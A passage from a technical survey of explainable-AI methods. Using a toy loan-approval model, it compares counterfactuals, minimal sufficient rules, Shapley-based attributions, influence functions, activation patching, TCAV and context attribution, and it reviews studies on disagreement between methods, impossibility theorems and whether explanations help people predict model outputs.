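| Minimal reversing sets | {B} and {A, C} | A past default would lead to refusal, and so would losing both other qualifications |

Each family consists of the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every set in the other family. Each reversing set must therefore share a feature with both {A, B} and {B, C}. B is in both, so {B} is one reversing set. A set without B must contain A and C, which gives {A, C}. In the other direction, a set that shares a feature with both {B} and {A, C} must contain B and either A or C, so the minimal sets are {A, B} and {B, C}.

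The same relationship holds for every classifier. If a sufficient set and a reversing set had no feature in common, someone could change the features in the reversing set while leaving the sufficient set alone, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same. So every sufficient set shares a feature with every reversing set. Conversely, suppose a set shares a feature with every reversing set but isn't sufficient. Then some input matches the applicant on this set but gets a different decision. The features on which that input differs from the applicant contain a reversing set that shares no feature with the original set, which contradicts the assumption.

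Ignatiev and colleagues established this result for explanations in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. It implies that a feature appears in some minimal rule exactly when it appears in some minimal reversal. Changing income alone can't reverse the approval, but income belongs to the minimal reversal {A, C}, so it must also appear in a minimal rule.

Programs can use the relationship to avoid the harder of two searches. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can efficiently list all the minimal reversing sets for a decision tree's output, but not all the minimal sufficient sets, because there can be far more sufficient sets. Suppose a lender has ten requirements, each with two ways to meet it, and an applicant meets all ten in both ways. There are ten minimal reversing sets, one for each requirement, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal sufficient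 sets.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that, for neural networks, computing reversing sets first and deriving the smallest rule from them is often faster than searching for the rule directly. The derivation can be hard in theory, but existing solvers handle it in practice.

### What one refused customer can show

The refused customer (1, 0, 1) in the lender's old files is one of the approved applicant's nearest neighbours and also a counterfactual that changes only B, the clean record. The lender can infer from this file that every rule guaranteeing the approval must mention B.

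A single file doesn't determine the rules, though. If {B} were the only reversing set, the clean record would be sufficient. The lender needs the other reversing set to see that it isn't sufficient, but none of the old files shows an applicant with only a clean record. A program that constructs new inputs could find that applicant, (0, 1, 0), but a search for the nearest counterfactual would stop at (1, 0, 1). The relationship therefore connects the full set of rules with the full set of counterfactuals, while users typically receive only one rule or one counterfactual.

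The relationship also weakens when a rule is only probably right. With a minimum precision of 0.7, "no past default" is an anchor, yet {B} shares no feature with {A, C}. The usual argument assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, and this can fail for probabilities. For the refused customer, the chance of a refusal is 5/8 when no features are fixed, but falls to 1/2 once the high income is fixed. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves a partial version of the relationship for probabilistic sets.

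Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples from film reviews. In one, a network wrongly classed "read book forget movie" as positive. When every word was replaced with a neutral one, restoring "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to produce the positive answer again. Replacing any one of those three words in the original sentence reversed the answer. This fits the strict relationship, since the one sufficient set shares a word with each of the three reversing sets.

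The other example was the odd sentence "you better choose Paul Verhoeven even watched", which the network classed as negative. Restoring "choose" alone produced the negative answer, but replacing only "Paul" in the full sentence reversed it. "Choose" was therefore sufficient with no other words around it, but not in general. A program that tests sufficiency from one starting point can thus report a rule that a counterfactual from another starting point refutes.

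### Whether high scores mean necessary or sufficient

Watson and colleagues use two probabilities to compare rules, scores and counterfactuals. For a condition c and an output y, they are

sufficiency = P(output is y, given that c holds)

necessity = P(c holds, given that the output is y)

An anchor's precision and the quantity that SHAP divides among the features can both be proved to be probabilities of sufficiency. A counterfactual is the smallest change whose sufficiency for the opposite output reaches a chosen threshold. Anchors returns one condition whose sufficiency is high enough, while a Shapley value averages how much a feature adds to sufficiency across many sets of features.

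Anchors reports no measure of necessity. "A and B" has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 2/3, since it applies to only two of the three kinds of approved applicant. Reporting "B and C" as well raises the combined necessity to 1. LENS, a program built by Watson and colleagues, returns all the minimal conditions above a threshold, together with their combined necessity. They tested it against SHAP on 50 credit applications and 25 emails. For every number of features from one to nine, the best set that LENS found was more sufficient than SHAP's highest-scoring features. This is unsurprising, because LENS chose its sets by their sufficiency, but it does show that the highest-scoring features don't necessarily form the best rule.

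Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define necessity differently. They ask how often changing a feature, with everything else held constant, would change the output. To illustrate their definitions, they use a model that gives a positive answer if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. This is the loan model in another form, with x₁ as the clean record. The two definitions of necessity give different results for it:

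| Feature | Sufficiency | Necessity (Watson and colleagues) | Necessity (Mothilal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high income | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B: no past default | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| C: long employment | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Two of the three kinds of approved applicant have a high income, which explains the 2/3. Only one of those two would lose the loan without it, because the other also has long employment, which explains the 1/2. Anyone told that a feature is "necessary" needs to know which of these two proportions the number measures.

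Mothilal and colleagues tested features that LIME and SHAP had ranked highly, using three datasets about income and credit. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let a program change only that feature and checked whether it could find a counterfactual. To test whether the feature was sufficient, they kept it fixed and let the program change the other features. If the program still found counterfactuals, the feature's value wasn't enough to guarantee the output.

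The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, the program found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three. It usually still found counterfactuals when a top-ranked feature was kept fixed. On hospital admissions data with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than changing its first-ranked one.

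This result comes partly from testing features one at a time. In the loan model, no feature is sufficient alone, and income isn't necessary for the approved applicant, but every feature belongs to a minimal rule. A feature that works only in combination with others can be neither necessary nor sufficient by itself and still merit a high score.

Mothilal and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals focus on necessity and attribution methods on sufficiency. This fits SHAP but not occlusion, an attribution method that removes one feature while keeping the rest. Occlusion's scores of 0, 1 and 0 for the approved applicant therefore measure necessity, as the nearest counterfactual does.

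## The same techniques applied to inputs, training data and internal parts

A lender can also ask how a decision depends on the training data or the network's internal parts, rather than on the applicant's features. It might ask whether the decision would change if one past customer had been missing from the training data, or if one unit inside the network were switched off.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that tracing an output to training data or internal components has the same structure as tracing it to input features. Each method scores the features, training cases or components for their influence on one output. Separate research communities developed the methods, but most rely on perturbation, gradients or linear approximation.

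| Technique | Input features | Training data | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Gradients | Plain gradient | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels is the counterpart of LIME for training data. It trains many copies of a model on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which training examples were in the subset. COAR adds up the scores of a model's components to predict the effect of switching off a group of them. These categories of technique overlap, since Zhang and colleagues accept that LIME and datamodels also use perturbation.

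Their full table has eight rows of techniques, and three of its 24 cells are empty. It lists no component method that uses the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes. It also lists no component method based on the Banzhaf value or other alternatives to the Shapley value, and no data method that learns a mask. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with ideas from the neighbouring columns.

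Two methods in the same row can use the same technique for different purposes. One feature method uses the Hessian to measure how features interact, while influence functions use it to estimate how a model's parameters would readjust. Zhang and colleagues concede that gradients also serve different purposes in the three columns.

Sarpong and Commey use "attribution" more narrowly, only for scores that divide one prediction among the input features, and treat example-based and concept-based explanations as separate kinds.

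### Training cases

The most direct way to measure a training case's influence is to leave it out, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Suppose the lender has a second model that sets loan size as a multiple of income. It learned a multiple of 2 from three past customers by minimising the squared errors, so a new applicant with an income of $20,000 gets a loan of $40,000.

| Past customer | Income | Loan | Change in the applicant's loan after retraining without this customer | Influence-function estimate |
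|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 5 | −0.46 | −0.43 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | +1.20 | +0.43 |

Retraining once per case is too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result with gradients, and statisticians had long used them for linear regression before Koh and Liang adapted them in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method imagines giving case m slightly more weight in training and calculates how fast the output would change:

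influence(m) = −∇M · H⁻¹ · ∇L(m)

- ∇L(m) is the gradient of the case's error with respect to the model's parameters. It measures how strongly the case pulls on them.
- H is the Hessian of the average training error. Its inverse turns the pull into a shift, which is small if the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place.
- ∇M is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, and turns the shift into a change in output.

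Removing one of n cases changes its weight by −1/n. For the third customer, ∇M is 2, H is 14/3 and ∇L is 3, so the influence is −9/7. Multiplying by −1/3 gives +3/7, or about 0.43.

The true effect is almost three times as large. The estimate uses a Hessian that still includes the third customer, who contributes 9 of its 14 units. In a dataset of thousands, one customer would normally contribute much less, so the estimate would be closer.

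The sign of an influence score depends on the convention. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction if it had been trained without the case, and a negative score means it would be more confident.

Neural networks don't meet the formula's assumptions, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and the Hessian often has no usable inverse. Barez and colleagues describe a common solution that replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that always has an inverse. The result then estimates how the parameters would change if the model gave more weight to one case while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. This differs from the effect of retraining from scratch without the case.

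The matrix is also enormous. For a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it would have a trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC instead stores two matrices with a million entries each. Researchers used a refinement of K-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that a more compressed method, LoRIF, has been used on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

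TracIn avoids the matrix. It takes copies of the model saved at different stages of training and, for each copy, multiplies the gradient for the training case by the gradient for the new case. It then adds the results, weighting each by the size of the training steps at that stage. A high total means that training on the first case tended to reduce the error on the new one.

Even exact retraining can give an ambiguous answer, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models by chance, for example when the order of the cases differs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how removing a case changes the distribution of possible models. When a model's behaviour affects which data it collects next, researchers must also decide whether removing a case changes the later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) finds that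 disagreements in this area are usually about which hypothetical situation a method studies, much like the dispute over removal rules for features.

### Influential and similar cases

The first past customer has the same income as the applicant and received the same loan. A nearest-neighbour search would return this customer's file, but removing it leaves the multiple at 2, because the other two customers alone produce the same result. The most influential customer has a higher income and received a smaller multiple.

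Many practical tools still search for similar cases because this is fast even on large collections. Pang et al. (2025) point out in *Large Language Model Sourcing* that using these tools means assuming that the most similar training cases had the most influence. This assumption can work reasonably well. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) found similarity methods very competitive at tracing generated samples back to groups of training data, although they use no information about how the model produced each sample.

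The difference is clearer in language models. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated a short English text, about playing frisbee with a dog, into Chinese. Influence functions picked out a training text about a singer's career in which English sentences alternated with Chinese translations. The subjects are unrelated, but both texts involve translation from English into Chinese. The tool OLMoTrace instead finds passages of the output that appear word for word in the training data. It can reveal memorised text but can't show how a model combined several sources.

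The most influential training cases can also be unhelpful to a user. Zhang and colleagues note that influence functions often select outliers and mislabelled cases, which affect many predictions. A variant called RelatIF selects cases whose influence on the prediction being explained is large compared with their overall influence.

An influential customer's file is an example when methods are classified by output, but the method identifies it by testing the effect of removing it from the training data, or by approximating that test. Nauta and colleagues sorted by output, so they had good reason to list influential cases with prototypes. The method doesn't fit Covert and colleagues' definition of removal, which covers only features.

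### Switching off parts of a network

Researchers can also remove a neuron, a layer or another component while a trained model runs, which is called ablation. Unlike removing a training case, ablation needs no retraining. As when they remove features, researchers have to choose what replaces the missing part. The options Zhang and colleagues list are zero, an average value, random noise, the value from another input and a learned replacement.

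The small network that makes the lender's eight decisions can show why the choice matters:

h = a + c − max(0, a + c − 1)

approve = max(0, b + h − 1)

As before, h is 1 for anyone with a high income or long employment. For the approved applicant, setting h to 0 leads to a refusal. Setting it to 3/4, its average over the eight kinds of applicant, gives an output of 3/4. If a researcher instead sets the max term in the first line to 0, both h and the output become 2. No real applicant could produce this state, so the result is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

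Activation patching avoids some of these artificial states by taking the replacement from another run. It involves three steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its internal values.
2. Run it on an altered input that produces a different output.
3. Run it on the altered input again, but restore one component to its saved value, and see how much of the original output returns.

If the altered input is an applicant with a past default, (1, 0, 1), restoring h has no effect because h was already 1. If it is an applicant with only a clean record, (0, 1, 0), restoring h brings back the approval. So h explains either the whole difference or none of it, depending on the comparison. Researchers who report activation patching results therefore need to state which altered input they used.

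Patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component by the gradient of the output with respect to that component. The estimate can fail when a unit is about to switch on. With (0, 1, 0), the input to the output unit is exactly 0, and standard software sets the gradient there to 0. Attribution patching would therefore estimate h's effect as 0, even though actually patching h restores the approval.

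Components can also substitute for each other, as income and employment do in the loan rule. Wang and colleagues found parts of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that compensate when others stop working, so removing one part at a time can understate its role. Finding the right part also doesn't guarantee control over the model's behavior. Hase and colleagues found that how well they could edit a fact in a language model was almost unrelated to where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, located that fact.

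Some methods belong in more than one category because they produce several kinds of attribution at once. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) presents an algorithm that traces one run of a language model backwards and scores both the model's components and the words in the prompt, without using gradients or patching.

### Where mechanistic interpretability belongs

Component attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Surveys differ on how this field relates to explainable AI. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability as one class of explanation methods, with activation patching as an example. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts the two, arguing that explainable AI works only in specific contexts while mechanistic interpretability describes systems in a more organised way.

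Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one approach to interpretability, alongside behavioural, input-attribution and concept-based methods. They require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening. Influence functions don't meet these criteria, but the survey covers them because researchers increasingly use them alongside mechanistic methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe a causal process and be open to refutation.

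*Explainability of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, divides the methods differently. It calls explanations of single outputs "local" and treats "global" and "mechanistic" as near synonyms. This combines scope with mechanism, and it doesn't fit the many methods that are both mechanistic and local. Activation patching, for example, explains the difference between two particular runs. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits (connected parts that perform a task together) explain how a model produced one specific word or part of a word.

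If explainable AI includes any attempt to help people understand a trained model, mechanistic interpretability is part of it, mostly as post-hoc and model-specific work. Surveys that separate the two seem to use "explainable AI" to mean the older methods that explain outputs through input features.

### TCAV and the meaning of "feature"

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how a model responds to a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes in a photograph of a zebra. It works in four steps:

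1. The user collects examples of the concept and a set of other examples.
2. The program records the network's internal values for both sets at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them.
3. The direction that leads from the other examples towards the concept becomes the concept vector v.
4. For each input x in a class, such as all zebra photographs, the program calculates the directional derivative, which is how fast the class score would rise if the internal values moved slightly in the direction v:

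S(x) = ∇f · v

TCAV takes the gradient ∇f with respect to the model's internal values. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose an analyst at the lender collects files of customers with "secure finances", and these are exactly the customers with a high income or long employment. In the layer with the values b and h, the concept vector points in the direction of h. For all three kinds of approved applicant, the output rises at the same rate as h, so S(x) is 1 and the TCAV score is 100%. The model's approvals therefore respond to the concept even though "secure finances" is not one of its inputs.

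Speith names TCAV, along with counterfactuals, as a method whose classifications don't agree at all.

| Label | Who uses it | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept model | Angelov and colleagues | The explanation concerns a human concept |
| Meta-explanation | Samek and Müller | The score combines results for many inputs |
| Numerical | Vilone and Longo | The user receives a number |
| Feature relevance | Speith | The number measures how much something matters to the output |

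"Numerical" describes only the format and is compatible with all the other labels. "Meta-explanation" is also easy to defend, since each directional derivative explains one input and TCAV combines them. "Concept model" and "feature relevance" do conflict, and the choice between them depends on what counts as a feature. If features are only the columns or pixels that enter the model, a concept isn't a feature, and TCAV needs its own category. If a feature can be any property the model represents, TCAV is a feature relevance method, although it usually describes a whole class instead of one prediction.

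Mechanistic researchers often use the second meaning. Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example, describe features as interpretable attributes encoded in a language model's internal values. "Feature attribution" may therefore refer to words in one paper and internal directions in another. Calling the first kind "input features" would remove most of the confusion.

Barez and colleagues classify concept vectors as concept-based and say the vectors generally provide no causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. But if researchers change the internal values along the same vector and observe the output, the work becomes mechanistic by their criteria, so the label depends partly on how the vector is used.

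Concepts can also be built into a model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of human concepts, then bases its answer only on those predictions. This makes the model easy to inspect and correct, but it tends to be less accurate if the list omits something important. Later designs let extra information through to recover the accuracy, but this makes part of the computation uninterpretable again.

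### Older types in surveys of language models

Surveys of language models keep many of the older types but arrange them differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers explanations based on input features, on knowledge inside the model and on training samples. These categories are close to the three columns in Zhang and colleagues' table, but the survey's training samples also include worked examples in a user's prompt. Those examples are inputs when the model runs, so they would be features in Zhang and colleagues' framework.

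*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) finds no universal taxonomy of explanation methods for language models. It sorts them into attention-based, gradient-based, feature attribution and example-based groups, and warns that the groups overlap. Like earlier classifications, this one defines some groups by how a method works and others by what it produces, but it adds attention as a mechanism.

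Atakishiyev and colleagues make larger changes. Feature attribution, once the centre of most taxonomies, becomes one of four main kinds of local explanation. The others are:

- natural language explanations, which the model writes when someone asks it to explain an answer;
- chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer;
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and uses them to produce the answer.

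Feature attribution still includes the older types, namely perturbation, gradient, surrogate and decomposition methods. The survey's formal definition of a local explanation also dates from an earlier period. It requires a simple function that approximates the model near one input, which describes LIME well but not a paragraph of text. Guidotti and colleagues had the same difficulty with heatmaps.

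#### Finding the passages behind an answer

If the lender's chatbot answers a question after reading ten policy documents, a customer may want to know which one the answer came from. Context attribution measures this by removing parts of the prompt. One version removes a single part at a time and typically measures how much less likely the original answer becomes without it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studies this version.

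This is occlusion with passages or words instead of image patches. The existing shortcuts are also familiar, with some fitting a surrogate to the results of many removals and others using gradients. Liaw and colleagues adapted a technique for predicting the effect of removing training data, the kind of exchange between columns that Zhang and colleagues had hoped for. Testing every word directly takes one run per word, but for a long prompt, the number of runs their method needs depends on the permitted error rather than the prompt's length. The guarantee holds only if the output responds smoothly enough when words are partly suppressed. They found evidence of this in a small language model, but they also say that researchers have no agreed way to suppress a word partly, so the removal rule is again open to choice.

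Removal has an additional problem with language models, whose weights may already contain the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when the prompt overlaps with this stored knowledge. In leave-one-out removal, for example, deleting a document may change little if the model can answer without it, even if the model did take its answer from the document.

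*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of text generation with evidence, uses "attribution" in another sense, which includes a model's ability to name sources for what it writes. A cited source may support an answer without having influenced it, and the reverse can also happen.

#### Explanations that the model writes

A written explanation can be classified by output, as text, but it has no obvious place in a classification by mechanism, because a model asked why it refused a loan can produce a reason without anyone removing a feature, reading a gradient or fitting a surrogate. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe such explanations as a separate output, usually written after the answer, that doesn't provide a verifiable record of the computation. A chain of thought differs because it comes before the answer and can affect it. But if a model writes that 10 − 3 + 5 = 12, the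 text alone doesn't show whether it did the arithmetic or recalled a pattern.

Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, adapted Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy to explanations that people get by prompting a model. They limit it to post-hoc, model-agnostic and local explanations, and leave out raw reasoning traces. Because these three properties are fixed, they drop the categories for scope and for use with different models. They also give less weight to mathematical constraints, such as how many branches a tree may have. They add the explanation's audience and goal instead, since the same system can write one account for a developer and another for an auditor.

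"Model-agnostic" means less for prompted explanations than for LIME, which tests a model's outputs on altered inputs. A prompted explanation can accompany any model because it requires no access to the internals, but it may not involve any tests, and it may even be written by a different model from the one that made the decision. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations tend to be more plausible than faithful to the model.

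## Whether the types predict how explanations behave

Someone who knows that a method is gradient-based or example-based knows roughly how it works or what it returns. The label would be more useful if it also predicted, for example, whether two methods will give similar scores to a loan applicant's features, or whether an explanation will help people anticipate the model's decisions.

### Which choices make removal methods agree

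Covert and colleagues combined options for the removal rule, the model behaviour and the summary into 80 methods, 68 of them new, to see how much each choice matters. For one comparison, they trained a model on census data to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They explained its predictions for 256 people using 30 methods that combined six removal rules with five summaries. They then measured the average Euclidean distance between the scores from methods that differed in only one choice.

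Neither choice always mattered more. Among the summaries, RISE's average output gave scores very different from the others. Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values and to the scores from removing or adding one feature at a time.

Four of the six removal rules gave similar scores. The exceptions were filling in default values and drawing from all possible values with equal probability. Two of the four similar rules draw missing values from the data, either separately for each feature or together, and their scores were almost identical. Of the other two, one trains a surrogate to handle missing features and the other trains a separate model for every selection of features. Covert and colleagues think the four agree because they all approximate conditional averaging. The choice between conditional averaging and independent replacement may therefore matter little when features depend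 on each other only weakly.

The results for the loan model are also mixed. Changing the summary from Shapley to Banzhaf values moves the approved applicant's scores by a distance of 0.14. Replacing zeros with averages moves the Shapley values further, by 0.24, but switching from Shapley values to removing one feature at a time moves the scores by 0.41.

The methods differed much more on handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels carry similar information. The surrogate could compensate almost completely for a single missing pixel, so removing one pixel at a time produced mostly noise. With the same surrogate, Shapley values highlighted the gap at the top of a 4 that distinguishes it from a 9. Replacing pixels with zeros could never assign importance to such a gap, because its pixels were already zero. The effect of a removal rule therefore depends on the summary and the data.

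These experiments can't show how much the choice of model behaviour matters, because Covert and colleagues never compared two behaviours on the same data. They explained output probabilities for the census data, the error on single images for the digits, and the error over the whole dataset for the breast cancer data.

The removal rule does predict how well a method performs on certain tests of faithfulness. A deletion test measures how quickly the model's error grows as the highest-scoring features are removed, so it needs its own removal rule. Covert and colleagues ran it on 100 images of digits with three rules. The table compares two methods that use Shapley values. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

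| Removal rule in the test | Explanation that uses zeros | Explanation that uses a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| A new model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 |

Each explanation ranks first when the test removes pixels the same way it does. The new model in the last row matches neither method exactly, but it also approximates conditional averaging, which favours the surrogate. Ranking methods by such a test may therefore show only which ones remove pixels as the test does.

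### Agreement within families

Practitioners regularly get conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

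Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and applied them to two perturbation-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, and four gradient-based ones: the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. If these families predict agreement, methods should agree more within a family than across families. They did so for some kinds of data but not others.

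On tabular data, the gradient methods split into two pairs. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is probably because gradient × input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the feature's value or its distance from a reference, while the other two don't. The loan model showed the same split for the applicant with a past default, where only the plain gradient assigned any importance to the repayment record.

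On news articles, the families predicted agreement better. The gradient methods ranked the words similarly. Integrated Gradients agreed least with the other gradient methods, but still more than it did with LIME or KernelSHAP. Even so, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

On photographs, the feature rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad it was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods disagreed about as much. But LIME and KernelSHAP scored large segments of each photograph, while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the difference may come from the size of the features rather than the family of method. This mismatch also prevented Krishna and colleagues from comparing the two families with each other on photographs.

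Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5. The paper's text gives no such median, and a single figure would not show how much the results varied.

The number of features may predict disagreement between methods better than their family does. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 features than on data about criminal defendants with seven, and more on text than on tables. They also disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining logistic regression, a much simpler model. But there were only a few datasets, and they differed in other ways too, so the effect of the number of features is hard to isolate.

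Practitioners already use types to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of its disagreements and gradient × input in only 7%. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. In another 33%, they cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, without referring to the explanation shown.

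Another response is to train models so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods differ. Agreement then depends partly on the model, and it doesn't show that the explanations are right, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

### What scores can reveal about a model

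People often use a feature's score to infer what would happen if the feature changed. For example, one group of medical researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the reference. Linearity here requires only that, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if it were the only one. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, although they belong to different families.

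A small example shows the problem. Suppose the size of a loan depends only on income. The applicant's income is 5, and the reference is an income of 0. The lender might have either of two models:

| Income | Loan under model 1 | Loan under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 (applicant) | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 9 |

Between these points, the loan changes in a straight line. Both models give the applicant a loan of 10 and the reference a loan of 4, so every complete method gives income a score of 6. But a slightly higher income would increase the loan under model 1 and reduce it under model 2. The score correctly accounts for the difference from the reference, yet it doesn't show whether earning more would help the applicant. Conversely, if model 1 gave a loan of 8 at an income of 0, the score would drop to 2, even though the model would behave the same near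 the applicant.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It concerns any two ways in which the output might respond as one feature varies within a chosen range around its current value. No rule based only on the scores can reliably tell the two responses apart if two conditions hold:

1. The feature can take values outside that range, and the reference includes some of them.
2. The possible models include ones that combine either response with simple behaviour elsewhere, made up of straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

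The conclusion is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When the question is whether a model's output rises or falls, specificity is the chance of answering correctly if the output rises, and sensitivity is the chance of answering correctly if it falls. Each is calculated for the model that makes that chance lowest. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem is about the worst-case model, so it doesn't imply that the scores mislead for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over the simple models *a*xⁿ − x, where the coefficient *a* is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1 and with certain references, the score has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of these models.

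However, all the common methods describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient can always detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. The proof also assumes that features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't cover the original loan model with its three yes-or-no features.

The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy both properties. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

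Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 inputs. They checked whether the scores could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

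The results depend more on whether a method examines only the neighbourhood of the input or compares the input with a distant reference than on whether it uses gradients or perturbations. Integrated Gradients did about as badly as SHAP, and LIME succeeded in some of the same places as the gradient. One reason for LIME's success may be that Bilodeau and colleagues used the version that adds Gaussian noise, which is closely related to SmoothGrad.

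Their alternative is to answer the question directly by running the model on many altered inputs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if the output can't change faster than the input. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

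### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation can also be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The students received one of five kinds of explanation:

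- LIME scores
- Anchors rules
- The most similar prototype, with scores for the features that made it similar
- A path of small edits leading to an input with a different output, which Hase and Bansal call a decision boundary explanation
- A combination of all four

In the forward simulation task, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They next studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual simulation task, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

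The design avoided two weaknesses of earlier studies. The model was wrong as often as it was right, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. They also had to answer every question, whereas students in the original Anchors study could skip some.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The same responses appear twice, once grouped by data and once by task.

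| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

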